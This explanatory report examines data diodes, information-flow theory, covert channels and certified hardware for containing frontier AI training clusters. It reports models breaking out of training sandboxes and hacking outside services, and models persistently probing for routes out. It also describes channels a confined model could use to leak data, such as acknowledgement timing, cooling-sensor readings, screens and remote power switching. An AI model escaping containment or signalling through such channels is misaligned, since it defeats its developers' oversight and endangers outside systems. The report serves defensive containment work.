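# Data diodes and one-way networks for isolating frontier AI training

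## What a data diode is, and what it would protect in AI training

A data diode is a network device that can physically carry data in only one direction. It is named after the electronic component that passes current one way. Government organisations developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to send information into classified networks without creating a way out. Operators of nuclear plants later adopted them for a different purpose. In principle, a diode could also sit between the internet and the computers a company uses to train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day). The link would let data in but not out, regardless of what the model had learned to do.

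A data diode's hardware restricts traffic to one direction. In the usual optical design, the receiving end has no transmitter connected to the line, so no program running there can send a signal back, even one that an attacker fully controls. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) reserves the term for devices with this physical property. Some vendors use it more loosely for "logical" diodes, in which a small operating system keeps the traffic one-way. These may be good products, but they rely on software, so a model that finds software flaws could defeat them as it could a firewall.

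Most internet use needs traffic in both directions. A browser sends a request, a server answers, and each side confirms what it has received. An inbound diode, which lets data in and nothing out, blocks the request, so a live web page will not load. A receiver behind the diode also cannot request a lost part of a file again, so the sending software has to build in some redundancy. An outbound diode, which lets data out and nothing in, allows the request but blocks the reply. Installing one of each side by side restores two-way traffic, and at least one commercial gateway combines several diodes to carry web sessions. Diodes in a network diagram are therefore weak evidence of one-way traffic until one has checked the direction of each.

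### Firewalls, air gaps and guards

A firewall filters two-way traffic using rules held in software. An administrator might write a rule that lets the machines inside reach one logging service, and the firewall then drops all other traffic. Story and den Besten explain that this does not amount to a diode because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall's software can change the rules. Even without such a flaw, the permitted connection to the logging service runs both ways, so an attacker who takes over that service has a route that the rules allow.

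How much this matters depends on how hard such flaws are to find. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. Zero-days have been scarce and valuable, and attackers have saved them for important targets because vendors patch flaws that are widely exploited. This has protected most users fairly well, but the protection is weakening because, as Story and den Besten note, AI is speeding up the discovery of zero-days. Ordinary companies will face outsiders with better tools, while a company that trains frontier models may have the best tool for finding flaws running inside its own firewall.

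An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so remote attackers have no network path into it. But people still need to move files and updates across the gap, usually on portable drives. This is slow and can let malware in, as when the Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB drive. A diode is appealing largely because it replaces hand-carried drives with a permanent link that sends data in only one direction.

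People also use the word "air gap" loosely. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls it "an underspecified term" and argues that it plays down the compromises involved in isolating services that need connections to work. The complaint is fair, because a cluster described as air-gapped may have no cable to the outside, or it may have a cable and a firewall rule that blocks the internet. Only the missing cable is reliable protection against a model that can break software, since such a model could get past the firewall.

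The last technology related to the diode is the cross-domain guard, software that inspects content passing between networks of different sensitivity. A firewall mainly restricts which services may communicate, whereas a guard opens each message and checks its format, digital signature, security label and perhaps wording. The first guards date from the late 1970s, and one early system had a person review email leaving a classified network. Designers keep the critical part of a guard small so that outside examiners can verify it, which should make it more robust than a typical firewall, but it is still a program that reads input an adversary may have written.

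A guard can, however, distinguish a textbook from malware, while a diode passes both. The two devices therefore complement each other, with the diode's hardware fixing the direction of flow and the guard's software filtering the content.

A diode's guarantee also covers only the link it sits on. On the test bench that Story and den Besten built, an ordinary two-way cable connected the same two computers as the diode, so that the sender could control the experiment. That was harmless in a test, but a forgotten management cable of the same kind in a data centre would let data bypass the diode.

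### Why the attacker may be the model

A training cluster consists of the connected accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), servers and storage on which a developer trains a model. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model does little except predict the next fragment of stored text. It has no tools and takes no actions. A cluster used only for pretraining would face much the same threats as any company with valuable files.

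Reinforcement learning (RL) is different because the model acts during training. It does so in an RL environment, which is a simulated task with tools and scoring, and earns rewards there. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the model writes a command, a server runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write its next command, sometimes over a very long series of steps. A scoring program then tests the repair, and the training software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists browsers, computer-use tools and code environments among what OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) use in training. OpenAI has a commercial reason to train this way because it sells agents that browse the web and operate apps for users.

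A cluster doing this work runs a lot of code that no person wrote and probably no person read. Developers confine such code to a sandbox, which uses software to limit what the code can access. SecurityWeek reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes model-generated or untrusted code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes other barriers around the sandboxes. These are virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the work from the real computer underneath, and beyond them a network perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. A diode would sit at that perimeter. It would matter only when a model tried to leave the cluster, and would not keep the model in its sandbox or stop it from moving around inside the cluster.

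A model can try to break out of its sandbox without any hostile purpose. If training rewards a high score, it also rewards getting that score by exploiting a hole in the sandbox. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI said the models in its best-known breakout were pursuing the goal of the benchmark they were taking, and Anthropic, after three incidents, found no evidence that its models had goals of their own. Those accounts are much less reassuring about containment than about motive, because the intrusion is the same for the affected systems whatever the model's purpose.

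Greater persistence makes the problem worse. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but OpenAI has described a newer model that often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Training is also when a developer can vouch least for a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

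OpenAI concluded from this that its boundary must be designed to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. That requirement is a reason to consider hardware, because software that was secure against last year's model may not be secure against the one now in training.

### Three aims and the direction each requires

People often conflate three aims when they discuss how to "secure" a training cluster. A one-way link helps with each aim only if it carries data in the right direction.

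| Aim | Where the attacker starts | Flow to block | Diode that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from acting on the outside world | Inside the cluster | Outbound | Inbound diode |
| Stop theft of the weights | Inside or outside | Outbound | Inbound diode |
| Stop outsiders from tampering with the cluster | Outside | Inbound | Outbound diode |

A model has to send data to break into an outside server or post on a forum. Without an outbound path it can do neither over the network, even if it controls every machine in the cluster.

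Blocking outbound traffic also protects the weights, whether the thief is a foreign intelligence service, an employee working from a terminal or the model copying itself. An intruder might still get malicious code in through the diode, but the code could not send the weights back out. An egress bandwidth limit (a cap on how much data can leave a facility per unit of time) can greatly slow theft, because a frontier model's weights make a very large file. It does almost nothing to stop a harmful command, which can fit in a single packet. A diode cannot stop theft that bypasses the network, such as an employee walking out with a drive.

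To prevent tampering, a developer needs to block the inbound flow, because an outsider who wants to corrupt the training data, plant a hidden behaviour in the model or wreck a run has to get something in. But a training cluster needs incoming text, software packages and new RL environments, and an inbound diode admits hostile material along with them. A developer who uses an inbound diode to contain the model must therefore deal with tampering by other means, such as a staging zone, an area outside the isolated cluster where staff gather and check incoming data before transfer. Blocking both directions would satisfy all three aims as far as the network goes, but that is an air gap, and staff would have to go back to carrying data on drives.

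Story and den Besten trace these directions to two formal models of security, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity, and existing installations fall into the same two groups. Military and intelligence agencies use diodes to let data flow from a less classified network to a more classified one. A nuclear plant usually does the opposite. Its engineers install an outbound diode because they want readings from the plant to reach people outside but worry that someone might send a command in.

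The two arrangements are easy to confuse because they use the same device under the same name. On a training cluster, the nuclear plant's arrangement would keep remote hackers out, but the model could still send the weights to anyone prepared to receive them, even though it would get no replies. Containing a model requires the classified network's arrangement, which lets data in but not out. The record of nuclear plants is still evidence of whether the hardware does what its makers claim, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a research organisation can get its work done when no data may leave.

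Some data eventually has to leave a training cluster, including the finished weights if anyone is to use the model. Day-to-day operation also creates outgoing traffic. When OpenAI reduced the internet connections of its research systems in the summer of 2026, it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A strict inbound diode would cut those too. Staff could read metrics and logs from inside the perimeter, and the cluster could run its own authentication service, though these arrangements cost money and are less convenient. Each outgoing connection a developer allows instead is a path out of the cluster, and its security depends on the software that controls it.

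A model needs web pages to learn to browse, which used to be the more serious objection to a diode. IANS reports that OpenAI itself counts connectivity as useful for teaching web skills, but the company has since built an offline copy of the web, with stored and indexed pages that a model can browse without touching the live internet. By Engadget's account, it considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. This is one company's recent judgement of its own process. If it holds up, all the traffic a model needs for training could flow inward, which would make an inbound diode practical.

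### The question for the evidence

The matter became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped a sandbox. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that another model found a way out of a supposedly offline environment on 20 September and that the company paused frontier training until 1 October.

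OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has begun to restrict access for its newest models. Neither policy implies one-way hardware. No public record shows a frontier laboratory training behind data diodes, so most of the evidence about them has to come from other settings, where the adversary was usually a person or malware. We need to judge from that evidence whether a one-way link at the edge of a training cluster can let in enough training data while stopping a model that is good at finding exploits from reaching the outside world. We also need to know what routes would remain open to the model even if the link worked perfectly.

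## What information-flow theory proves about one-way links

The theory behind data diodes dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when the US military wanted to keep secrets of different classification levels on shared computers. Researchers looked for rules that would keep secrets from people without clearance, even if some programs on the machine were malicious. Although this work wasn't about AI, it applies to a training cluster because the proofs depend on which way information can move, not on how capable the programs are.

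### Confidentiality and integrity

The Bell–LaPadula model deals with confidentiality. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid its foundations at MITRE, a US research contractor. The model divides a system into subjects, which act (users and programs), and objects, which hold information (files and messages). Each has a security level, and two rules govern access:

- A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
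- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's.

The reading rule stops people from reading material above their clearance. The writing rule stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into a public file, which matters if the program contains a Trojan horse (malicious code hidden in something useful). Together, the rules let information move only to higher classification levels.

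The simplest way to label a training cluster is to assign everything inside it one high level and the internet a low one. An inbound diode then enforces both rules at the boundary, since the machines inside can read what arrives but cannot write to anything outside. Story and den Besten observe that confidentiality then holds even if an attacker, which here may be the model, controls every machine inside.

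Ken Biba reversed the model in a MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He wanted to protect a system's integrity, meaning that people can trust it to keep behaving as its creators intended. According to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, only one of his three policies, "strict integrity", had much lasting influence. Under this policy, now called the Biba model, a subject may read only at its own integrity level or above and write only at its own level or below, so doubtful information cannot flow up into something people rely on.

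A training cluster should have high integrity, while the internet has low integrity because anyone can publish there. Every web page that enters through an inbound diode breaks Biba's reading rule, so the diode gives no integrity. Under another Biba policy, the low-water mark, anything a system produces takes the integrity level of its lowest-integrity input. The lecture notes *Integrity Policies* (2008) call this too simplistic because "everything gets contaminated", but it seems to describe pretraining fairly, since a model trained on the open web would have the integrity of the open web.

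A diode can do much more for confidentiality than for integrity because, as Purdue University's *Integrity* points out, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Protecting integrity therefore requires trusting some program to behave well, whereas a diode can protect confidentiality without trusting any program inside.

Ray (2018) notes that combining the two models with a single label for both secrecy and integrity makes their rules conflict, so nothing may flow. Using two independent labels avoids this and also helps define the purpose of a staging zone. Data that staff have checked there is low in secrecy and high in integrity, so both models allow it into the cluster.

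| Flow | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to cluster | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cluster to internet | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Internet to staging zone | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a trusted check raises the data's integrity |
| Staging zone to cluster | Allowed | Allowed |

The trusted check is the hard part, and the cluster's integrity is only as good as that check.

Releasing a finished AI model is awkward under Bell–LaPadula because the weights have to move from a high level to a low one. Some defenders of Bell–LaPadula read it as forbidding any change in an object's level. McLean (1987) rejected that reading because one of Bell–LaPadula's published rules changes levels. A system can therefore obey the rules and still disclose a secret by relabelling it. A diode does not protect against a bad decision to release something.

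### Non-interference

Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that rules about reading and writing also miss leaks through covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody built or permitted them to. For example, a program with access to secrets might signal to another by filling a shared disk and emptying it again.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what an observer can see. They described a system as a machine that changes state as users issue commands and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of its commands from the history would make no difference to what the other group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands, w′ the same sequence without the commands issued inside the cluster, and view(w) what outsiders see after w. Non-interference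 then requires:

view(w) = view(w′) for every w

With an inbound diode, "inside" means everything in the cluster, including the model, and "outsiders" means anyone who can watch the sending end of the link. What outsiders see through the link depends only on the state of the sending end, and no command issued inside can change that state because no signal travels back. If we go through any history one command at a time and delete the inside commands, the sending end is therefore in the same state at every step, and outsiders see the same thing through the link.

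The definition covers every history w, including those that contain exploits nobody has discovered yet, so the guarantee does not weaken as models get better at hacking. Proving the same thing about a firewall would require showing that no sequence of commands can ever rewrite its rules or get around them.

The proof covers only the system as modelled. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can presumably get information in other ways, which they did not try to describe. For example, if heavy computation inside the cluster made the lights flicker in the sender's room, information would get out even though the equation still held in the model.

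### Adding up the remaining channels

Non-interference is all or nothing, so it is of limited use for a facility where a few outward paths remain. Information theory offers a measure for those paths, called capacity, which is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. If n channels lead out of the cluster, then:

C(total) ≤ C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

A working inbound diode adds zero to this sum. The bound is valid only if the list is complete and each figure is a true maximum, including when the model uses several channels together.

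Suppose the engineers have forgotten one maintenance link that can carry 1 kbit/s, or 10.8 MB a day. Sending a terabyte of weights over it would take about 250 years, but sending a 10 kB attack program would take 80 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a second.

This is one reason to agree with Moskowitz and Kang's *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is. The danger depends on whether the most harmful short message would fit.

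### Why acknowledgements leak

An ordinary reliable transfer depends on replies. The sender keeps a copy of each message until the receiver acknowledges it, and resends the message if the receiver reports an error or doesn't reply in time. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the dilemma this creates for transfers from a low security level to a high one, which are unreliable without acknowledgements, though acknowledgements can make them insecure.

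One might try to solve this by stripping the acknowledgement down to a bare "received". The receiver would still control when it arrives, however. Kang and Moskowitz explained how two Trojan horses, one on each side, could exploit the timing in a system that holds messages in a buffer between them:

1. The high-side program stops taking messages until the buffer is full.
2. The sender now gets an acknowledgement only when the high-side program frees a space.
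3. The high-side program frees a space after the shortest possible delay, T, to send a 0, or after 2T to send a 1.

The low-side program reads these delays without error. With two delay lengths, the channel carries (1/T) × log₂((1 + √5)/2) bits per unit of time, or about 0.69/T. With more lengths, the rate approaches 1/T. If T were one millisecond, empty replies could leak nearly 1,000 bits per second, about as much as the forgotten maintenance link.

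The attack needs a cooperating program on the sending machine. An outside hacker could install one, and perhaps the model could too, if a malformed acknowledgement let it exploit a flaw in the sender's software.

An inbound diode removes the reply and this channel with it, at the cost of a sender that never learns whether anything arrived.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

In the 1990s, Kang and Moskowitz at the US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump, a trusted device that sits between the two sides and limits the return flow instead of removing it. The Pump stores each incoming message in its own buffer, sends the acknowledgement itself, and forwards the message to the high side separately.

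The Pump also adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. The average delay depends on how quickly the high side has recently accepted messages. If a Trojan horse slows the high side to fill the buffer, the acknowledgements also slow down, so the buffer rarely fills and each covert signal takes far longer to send. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1/(nT), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds. With T still at one millisecond and room for 100 messages, the leak falls to 10 bits per second, or 108 kB a day. Honest users lose almost no performance.

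The argument for that bound is somewhat less rigorous than the proof for a diode. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways to exploit the Pump. For one of these, signalling through the average delay itself, they found a full analysis too complicated and argued qualitatively that the same limit should apply.

The Pump's guarantee also depends on its software being correct. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz planned to show this through simulation, formal proof and testing in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997). At that point they had not studied how the algorithms behaved during connection set-up, error handling or recovery. The laboratory later built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*.

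A leak of 108 kB a day from a training cluster might be tolerable if theft of the weights were the only worry, but it is more than enough to send commands to an accomplice outside. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz warned that someone with every other route cut off may use the timing of acknowledgements to send information out, and a confined model would be in that position.

### How two diodes can form a loop

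Suppose a developer wants training data to come in and logs to go out, and installs a diode for each, both of which work perfectly. Machine A, outside the cluster, sends training data through the inbound diode to machine B, inside it. Machine C, also inside, sends logs through the outbound diode to machine D, outside.

If B can reach C over the cluster's own network, and D can reach A over the internet, the four machines form a ring. The model writes a request for a web page into a log, and C sends the log to D. A program on D fetches the page and passes it to A, which sends it through the inbound diode to B. The model can then browse the web, though slowly. Non-interference fails too, because what people see at D depends on what happens in the cluster.

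One can break the ring outside the cluster by ensuring that nothing on D can influence what A sends. The model then gets no replies, although it can still send data out. This separation is also hard to maintain when A collects pages from the web, because a model that got a message published somewhere might only have to wait for the collecting software to bring back an answer.

Breaking the ring inside the cluster is better for containment. Engineers would make sure that nothing the model can reach can influence C, which might carry only readings from separate sensors on the cooling system. The model could then neither hold a conversation nor send files. But the temperature depends on how hard the chips are working, so a model that controlled its own workload might still be able to signal slowly through those readings, which therefore belong in the capacity sum.

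A developer could also require all outgoing data to pass through a reviewer. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows this because it does not require flows to be transitive. The cluster may be allowed to send data to the reviewer, and the reviewer to the outside, even if the cluster may not send data outside directly. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, describes a 1992 report from SRI International, a research institute, as the accepted way to extend non-interference to these cases. A developer might use this extension to prove that every message goes through the reviewer, but not that the reviewer will notice something hidden in a log.

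### A 2026 proof for AI terminals

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, apply related reasoning to AI hardware. They consider a terminal, for instance in a clinic, that receives data over a one-way link and runs a trained model but does no training itself. They disclose a provisional patent application on aspects of the design, which gives them an interest in its success.

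Their remote adversary has the network abilities of a nation state and may control any machine on the institution's connected networks. It cannot touch the terminal, show anything to its camera or transmit radio signals at it. A separate physical adversary can do all of those things. Srinivasan and Vasu claim to eliminate only network attacks by the remote one, and they make the argument in four frameworks:

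- **Attack surface:** They sort the terminal's interfaces by how close an attacker must be to use them, and find none that a remote attacker can reach.
- **Channel reachability:** Remote compromise needs a channel that the attacker can write to from afar and the terminal reads. They go through the interfaces one by one and find no such channel.
- **Graph isolation:** They treat the institution's network as a graph of connected machines. A terminal with no network interface is not in the graph, so no chain of hacked machines leads to it.
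- **Session cryptography:** A nearby device shows the terminal a fresh decryption key as an optical signal, and the terminal keeps the key only in temporary memory.

All this rests on the stated assumptions that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery, that standard encryption is secure, that the terminal verifies a digital signature on incoming data before processing it, and that the site is physically secure.

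The signature assumption matters most for a comparison with training. Srinivasan and Vasu accept that a one-way channel could carry malformed packets, poisoned weights and other hostile input, and they rely on the signature check to block it. But a signature only proves who sent the data. A training cluster could still receive malicious web pages that an uncompromised staging zone signed without detecting the problem.

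The paper's graph argument also fits a diode poorly. An inbound diode is a one-way network connection, so the graph should include an arrow from the sender to the terminal. A worm that needed no replies could follow that arrow if the signature check failed. The paper applies the argument to three arrangements: a receive-only broadcast terminal, a hardware diode, and an ordinary network connection with outgoing traffic disabled in software. The ordinary connection keeps its standard network card, which contradicts the premise that the terminal has no network interface. The prototype used a satellite receiver, so it did not test the diode version.

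The most useful result for training restates the principle behind every diode, that software cannot create a transmitter the hardware lacks. However, Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal displays its results as an optical signal for a patient's phone to read, and the phone is on the internet. They consider outsiders who might photograph the screen but do not treat the model as an adversary. A hostile model could use the screen to send messages, so the screen's capacity as an outbound channel is not zero.

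### The assumptions behind the proofs

Applying these proofs to a real training cluster requires assumptions that can't be checked mathematically. If any of them is false, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that cluster.

- The diode's hardware is physically one-way, engineers have installed it in the right direction, and no supplier has hidden a return path in it.
- The engineers have found every other connection, and have either removed it or added it to the capacity sum.
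- Sound, heat, radio emissions and power use carry no information to anyone who could use it.
- Nobody carries data out by hand without permission, and the people who approve releases make sound decisions.
- Nothing the model controls can influence the source of an outbound diode. Otherwise that diode's full capacity belongs in the sum.
- For integrity, the signing keys are safe and inspection catches hostile content before it enters.

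## Bench tests of optical diodes

The proofs assume that a link carries data one way. Story and den Besten built such a link and measured how well it delivers data. They tested it on pairs of small desktop computers, with no AI training involved, but the hardware would treat training data the same way. Their main finding was that the receiving programs often lost data until the researchers found better settings, while the fibre itself hardly ever lost any.

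### A diode from $70 of parts

The build uses two media converters, small boxes that turn the electrical signals of a network cable into light and back again. Each has a transmit port and a receive port, and a normal link runs one fibre in each direction. Story and den Besten used a single direction, plus a splitter that divides the light from one fibre between two others. They followed instructions from an open-source project and paid about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. The assembly has four steps:

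1. Connect the sender's transmit port to the splitter's input.
2. Connect one of the splitter's outputs to the receiver's receive port.
3. Connect the other output to the sender's own receive port.
4. Cover the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape.

No fibre leads away from the receiver's transmit port, so the tape is an extra precaution.

The link fails without the loop that returns the sender's own light. Ethernet devices agree on their settings before they exchange data, and they can't finish this negotiation if the sending converter receives no light. A guide on GitHub, *data diode*, describes a related obstacle called Far End Fault. Many converters stop transmitting when they stop receiving, which on an ordinary link alerts both ends to a broken cable. Some converters have a switch that turns this feature off. Because of the loop, the sender's link will look healthy even after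 someone has unplugged the receiver.

Address lookup causes a similar problem. Before a computer can send to an internet address on its local network, it needs the matching hardware address. It broadcasts a request and waits for the device with that internet address to reply. A device behind a diode can't reply, so Story and den Besten entered the receiver's hardware address by hand, which requires administrator rights. Some programs avoid the problem by sending to a broadcast address, which every device on the link accepts.

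Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. Some vendors don't publish prices. Buyers of the Fox DataDiode, for example, have to ask, according to NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023). The higher price can include transfer software, support and independent certification. Both cheap and commercial diodes cost very little compared with a frontier training cluster, so an AI developer would probably choose based on speed and assurance. Cheap diodes are more useful for trying out one-way transfer before committing to it.

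### Sending data without replies

Most internet software uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which opens every connection with a handshake. The sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. Across a diode the receiver's acceptance never arrives, so the connection fails before the sender has sent any data. TCP would also fail after the handshake, because the diode blocks the acknowledgements it relies on, which leak information in the other direction.

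A data diode works with any protocol that needs no handshake across it, according to *Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2025), a specification for the diode maker Sentyron. The usual choice is the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), in which the sender addresses a packet, transmits it and moves on to the next.

Applications that support only TCP can still use a diode if a proxy server stands on each side. The sending proxy keeps a normal TCP connection with the application and sends the content through the diode. The receiving proxy then opens a new TCP connection to the destination. NCC Group describes the Fox DataDiode as working through proxies. The application receives confirmation only that its data reached the sending proxy, so it may treat the data as delivered before it reaches the destination, or even if it never does.

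The simplest way to build in redundancy against lost packets is repetition, which doubles the traffic if every packet goes out twice.

Forward error correction does the same job with less extra data. Suppose the sender has two packets, A and B, and adds a third, A ⊕ B, which has a 1 wherever A and B differ and a 0 wherever they match. If B goes missing, the receiver can compute it:

A ⊕ (A ⊕ B) = B

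The same method recovers A, so one repair packet protects against the loss of either. More elaborate codes add r repair packets to k data packets, and the receiver can rebuild the data from any k of the k + r. UDPcast, one of the programs that Story and den Besten tested, uses a code of this kind. Sending 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets adds 25% to the traffic, and the receiver can still rebuild the data after losing any 32 of the 160.

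The receiver cannot tell from either method whether the finished file is correct. To make this possible, the sender can include a checksum, a short value computed from the whole file. The receiver computes its own checksum and compares the two. A mismatch shows that the transfer failed, but the checksum cannot be used to repair the file.

### Coloured chunks

Story and den Besten wrote their own program, pydiode, which relies on repetition and a checksum. It divides data into chunks of 100 packets by default and sends each whole chunk twice. A short header on each packet gives its position in the chunk, so the receiver can put packets in order and use the second copy to replace any missing from the first.

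The receiver also needs a way to tell a second copy from new data, because both begin with a packet numbered zero. pydiode therefore labels the chunks "red" and "blue" in turn. After a run of red packets, a red packet numbered zero starts a repeat and a blue one starts the next chunk. When the data runs out, the sender transmits a "black" chunk that marks the end of the file and carries a checksum of everything sent.

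Sending the whole chunk before repeating it helps because packets tend to go missing in runs. If the sender transmitted each packet twice in a row, a run of losses would include both copies. With 100 packets between a packet and its repeat, pydiode can recover from a run of up to 100 lost packets.

Most of the runs Story and den Besten saw were well below this limit. In rare trials on Linux, however, packets went missing for reasons they couldn't explain, with a total of 109 lost in the worst trial. An unbroken run of that length could destroy both copies of a few packets. The checksum would reveal the damage, and an operator can raise the number of repeats, but the default settings don't guarantee delivery.

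pydiode is free and open source. ClarkuCSCI's *pydiode* page shows how to run both ends on one computer, so people can try the software without building the hardware.

### Ten thousand transfers per setting

Each trial sent 1 Gbit (125 MB) of random data through the diode and compared checksums of the data sent and received. Story and den Besten ran 10,000 trials for every combination of settings. Most tests used two Intel mini PCs running Linux, and others used two Apple Mac minis. Besides pydiode, they tested three existing programs: UDPcast, the general-purpose network tool netcat, and lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. They also wrote a program that recorded which packets were lost and had no repetition or error correction, so that a single lost packet would spoil a transfer.

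The bare program failed in 18,484 of its 400,000 Linux trials. By counting errors in the operating system, Story and den Besten traced 99.99% of the lost packets to overflows of the receive buffer, where Linux holds incoming packets until a program reads them. If the program is busy, perhaps writing earlier data to disk, the buffer fills up and Linux discards whatever arrives next. About one packet in 50 million disappeared for any other reason.

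According to the published success rates, about 99% of the failures came from two poor choices that the researchers had included for comparison: sending small packets at full speed, and receiving with a program that had to stop reading while it wrote. When a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) did the writing and the packets were the largest allowed, all 10,000 transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s.

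The programs with more features gave these results on Linux:

| Program | Setting | Successful transfers | Average time for 1 Gbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No options for reliability | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No error correction, full speed | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
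| pydiode | Each chunk sent once, full speed | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Each chunk sent twice, full speed | 100% | 2.35 s |

Error correction helped, but a small amount wasn't enough because an overflowing buffer discards many neighbouring packets at once. Story and den Besten advise developers to speed up the receiving program before adding error correction, because the extra processing could slow the receiver enough to lose more packets.

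Slower transfers sometimes failed more often, contrary to earlier advice to send slowly. With the receiver that stopped reading in order to write, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 75.29% at 750 Mbit/s and 99.61% at full speed. The Macs sometimes showed the same pattern. The paper doesn't fully explain it, and with better receivers on Linux, slower sending was more reliable. But slowing the sender in response to lost data could make the losses worse. For this reason, pydiode keeps its output at a constant rate, adding repeats and padding when its input slows down.

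When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited, and Story and den Besten had to stop it after 60 seconds. In one trial a UDPcast receiver ran for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. Behind a diode, a stuck receiver can't alert the sender, which would keep transmitting data that isn't being received.

The choice of program also affects how much code staff would have to check. A receiver inside a training cluster reads data that an outsider may have written, so a bug in it could let an attacker take over the machine. pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and needs only Python's standard library. lidi has 3,592 lines but depends on 887,355 lines of third-party code. For a cluster that has to resist tampering, pydiode's smaller amount of code to check might matter more than lidi's higher speed.

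These tests are good evidence that ordinary computers can move data reliably without replies. They are weaker evidence that the link is one-way, because Story and den Besten report no attempt to send anything backwards. The one-way property follows from how they built the link. They also didn't test against an adversary, or examine whether someone could tamper with the device or whether a supplier had altered the parts.

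### What certification examines

Independent certification fills part of that gap. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor requests the evaluation and writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions it needs. A licensed laboratory then tests those claims, and a certification body reviews the work. Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and indicate how thorough the examination was. At EAL7, the developer must also describe the design in a formal notation with a mathematically defined meaning.

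Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified a 10 Gbit/s diode from the Danish company Arbit at EAL7, the highest assurance level, in February 2026. The device is a small module that plugs into the receiving computer. Its photodiode turns light into an electrical signal, and it has no light source that could send data back. It also has no software or settings. This simplicity probably makes a diode one of the few network products for which EAL7 is practical.

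Arbit tests every module it makes. For certification, a laboratory checked that the product matched its design and then tried to break the one-way property. It concluded that the module would resist attackers with "high attack potential" in its intended environment. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) assumes skilled, motivated attackers on both sides of the link. This is close to the case of a model that controls the receiving machines and has an accomplice outside.

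BSI also checked the supply chain and confirmed that Arbit's development and production site met the security requirements and that customers receive the sealed module in person. These measures make it hard to swap the device in transit, but they give less assurance against a chip supplier who hides something in a component before it reaches Arbit.

Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, gives more detail about the attacks in a Dutch evaluation of the Fox diode, which Sentyron now makes. Evaluators spent all ten days of testing trying to disturb the diode's physical operation. They measured how much of a signal from the downstream side, where data comes out, could leak into the power supply. This tests one-way flow more rigorously than any of Story and den Besten's bench tests, but ten days is short compared with the years a training cluster might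 rely on the device.

Ton warns that the Fox diode is "critically dependent" on its delivery process and its surroundings. The conditions in the security target by van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh show what this could mean for a training cluster:

- **Power:** Nobody on the downstream side may control the diode's power through the network. The Fox diode shines a light back at the sender to keep the link up, and this light normally carries no data. But someone who could switch the diode on and off could make the light blink, and the sender would see it. Data centres often use power equipment that staff control remotely, so a model that got into that equipment might be able to signal this way.
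- **Other connections:** Diodes of this type must be the only link between the two networks, and all of them must point the same way. A cluster with one diode for incoming data and another for outgoing logs would violate this condition.
- **Physical protection:** The site must store and operate the diode under the stricter of the two networks' security rules.
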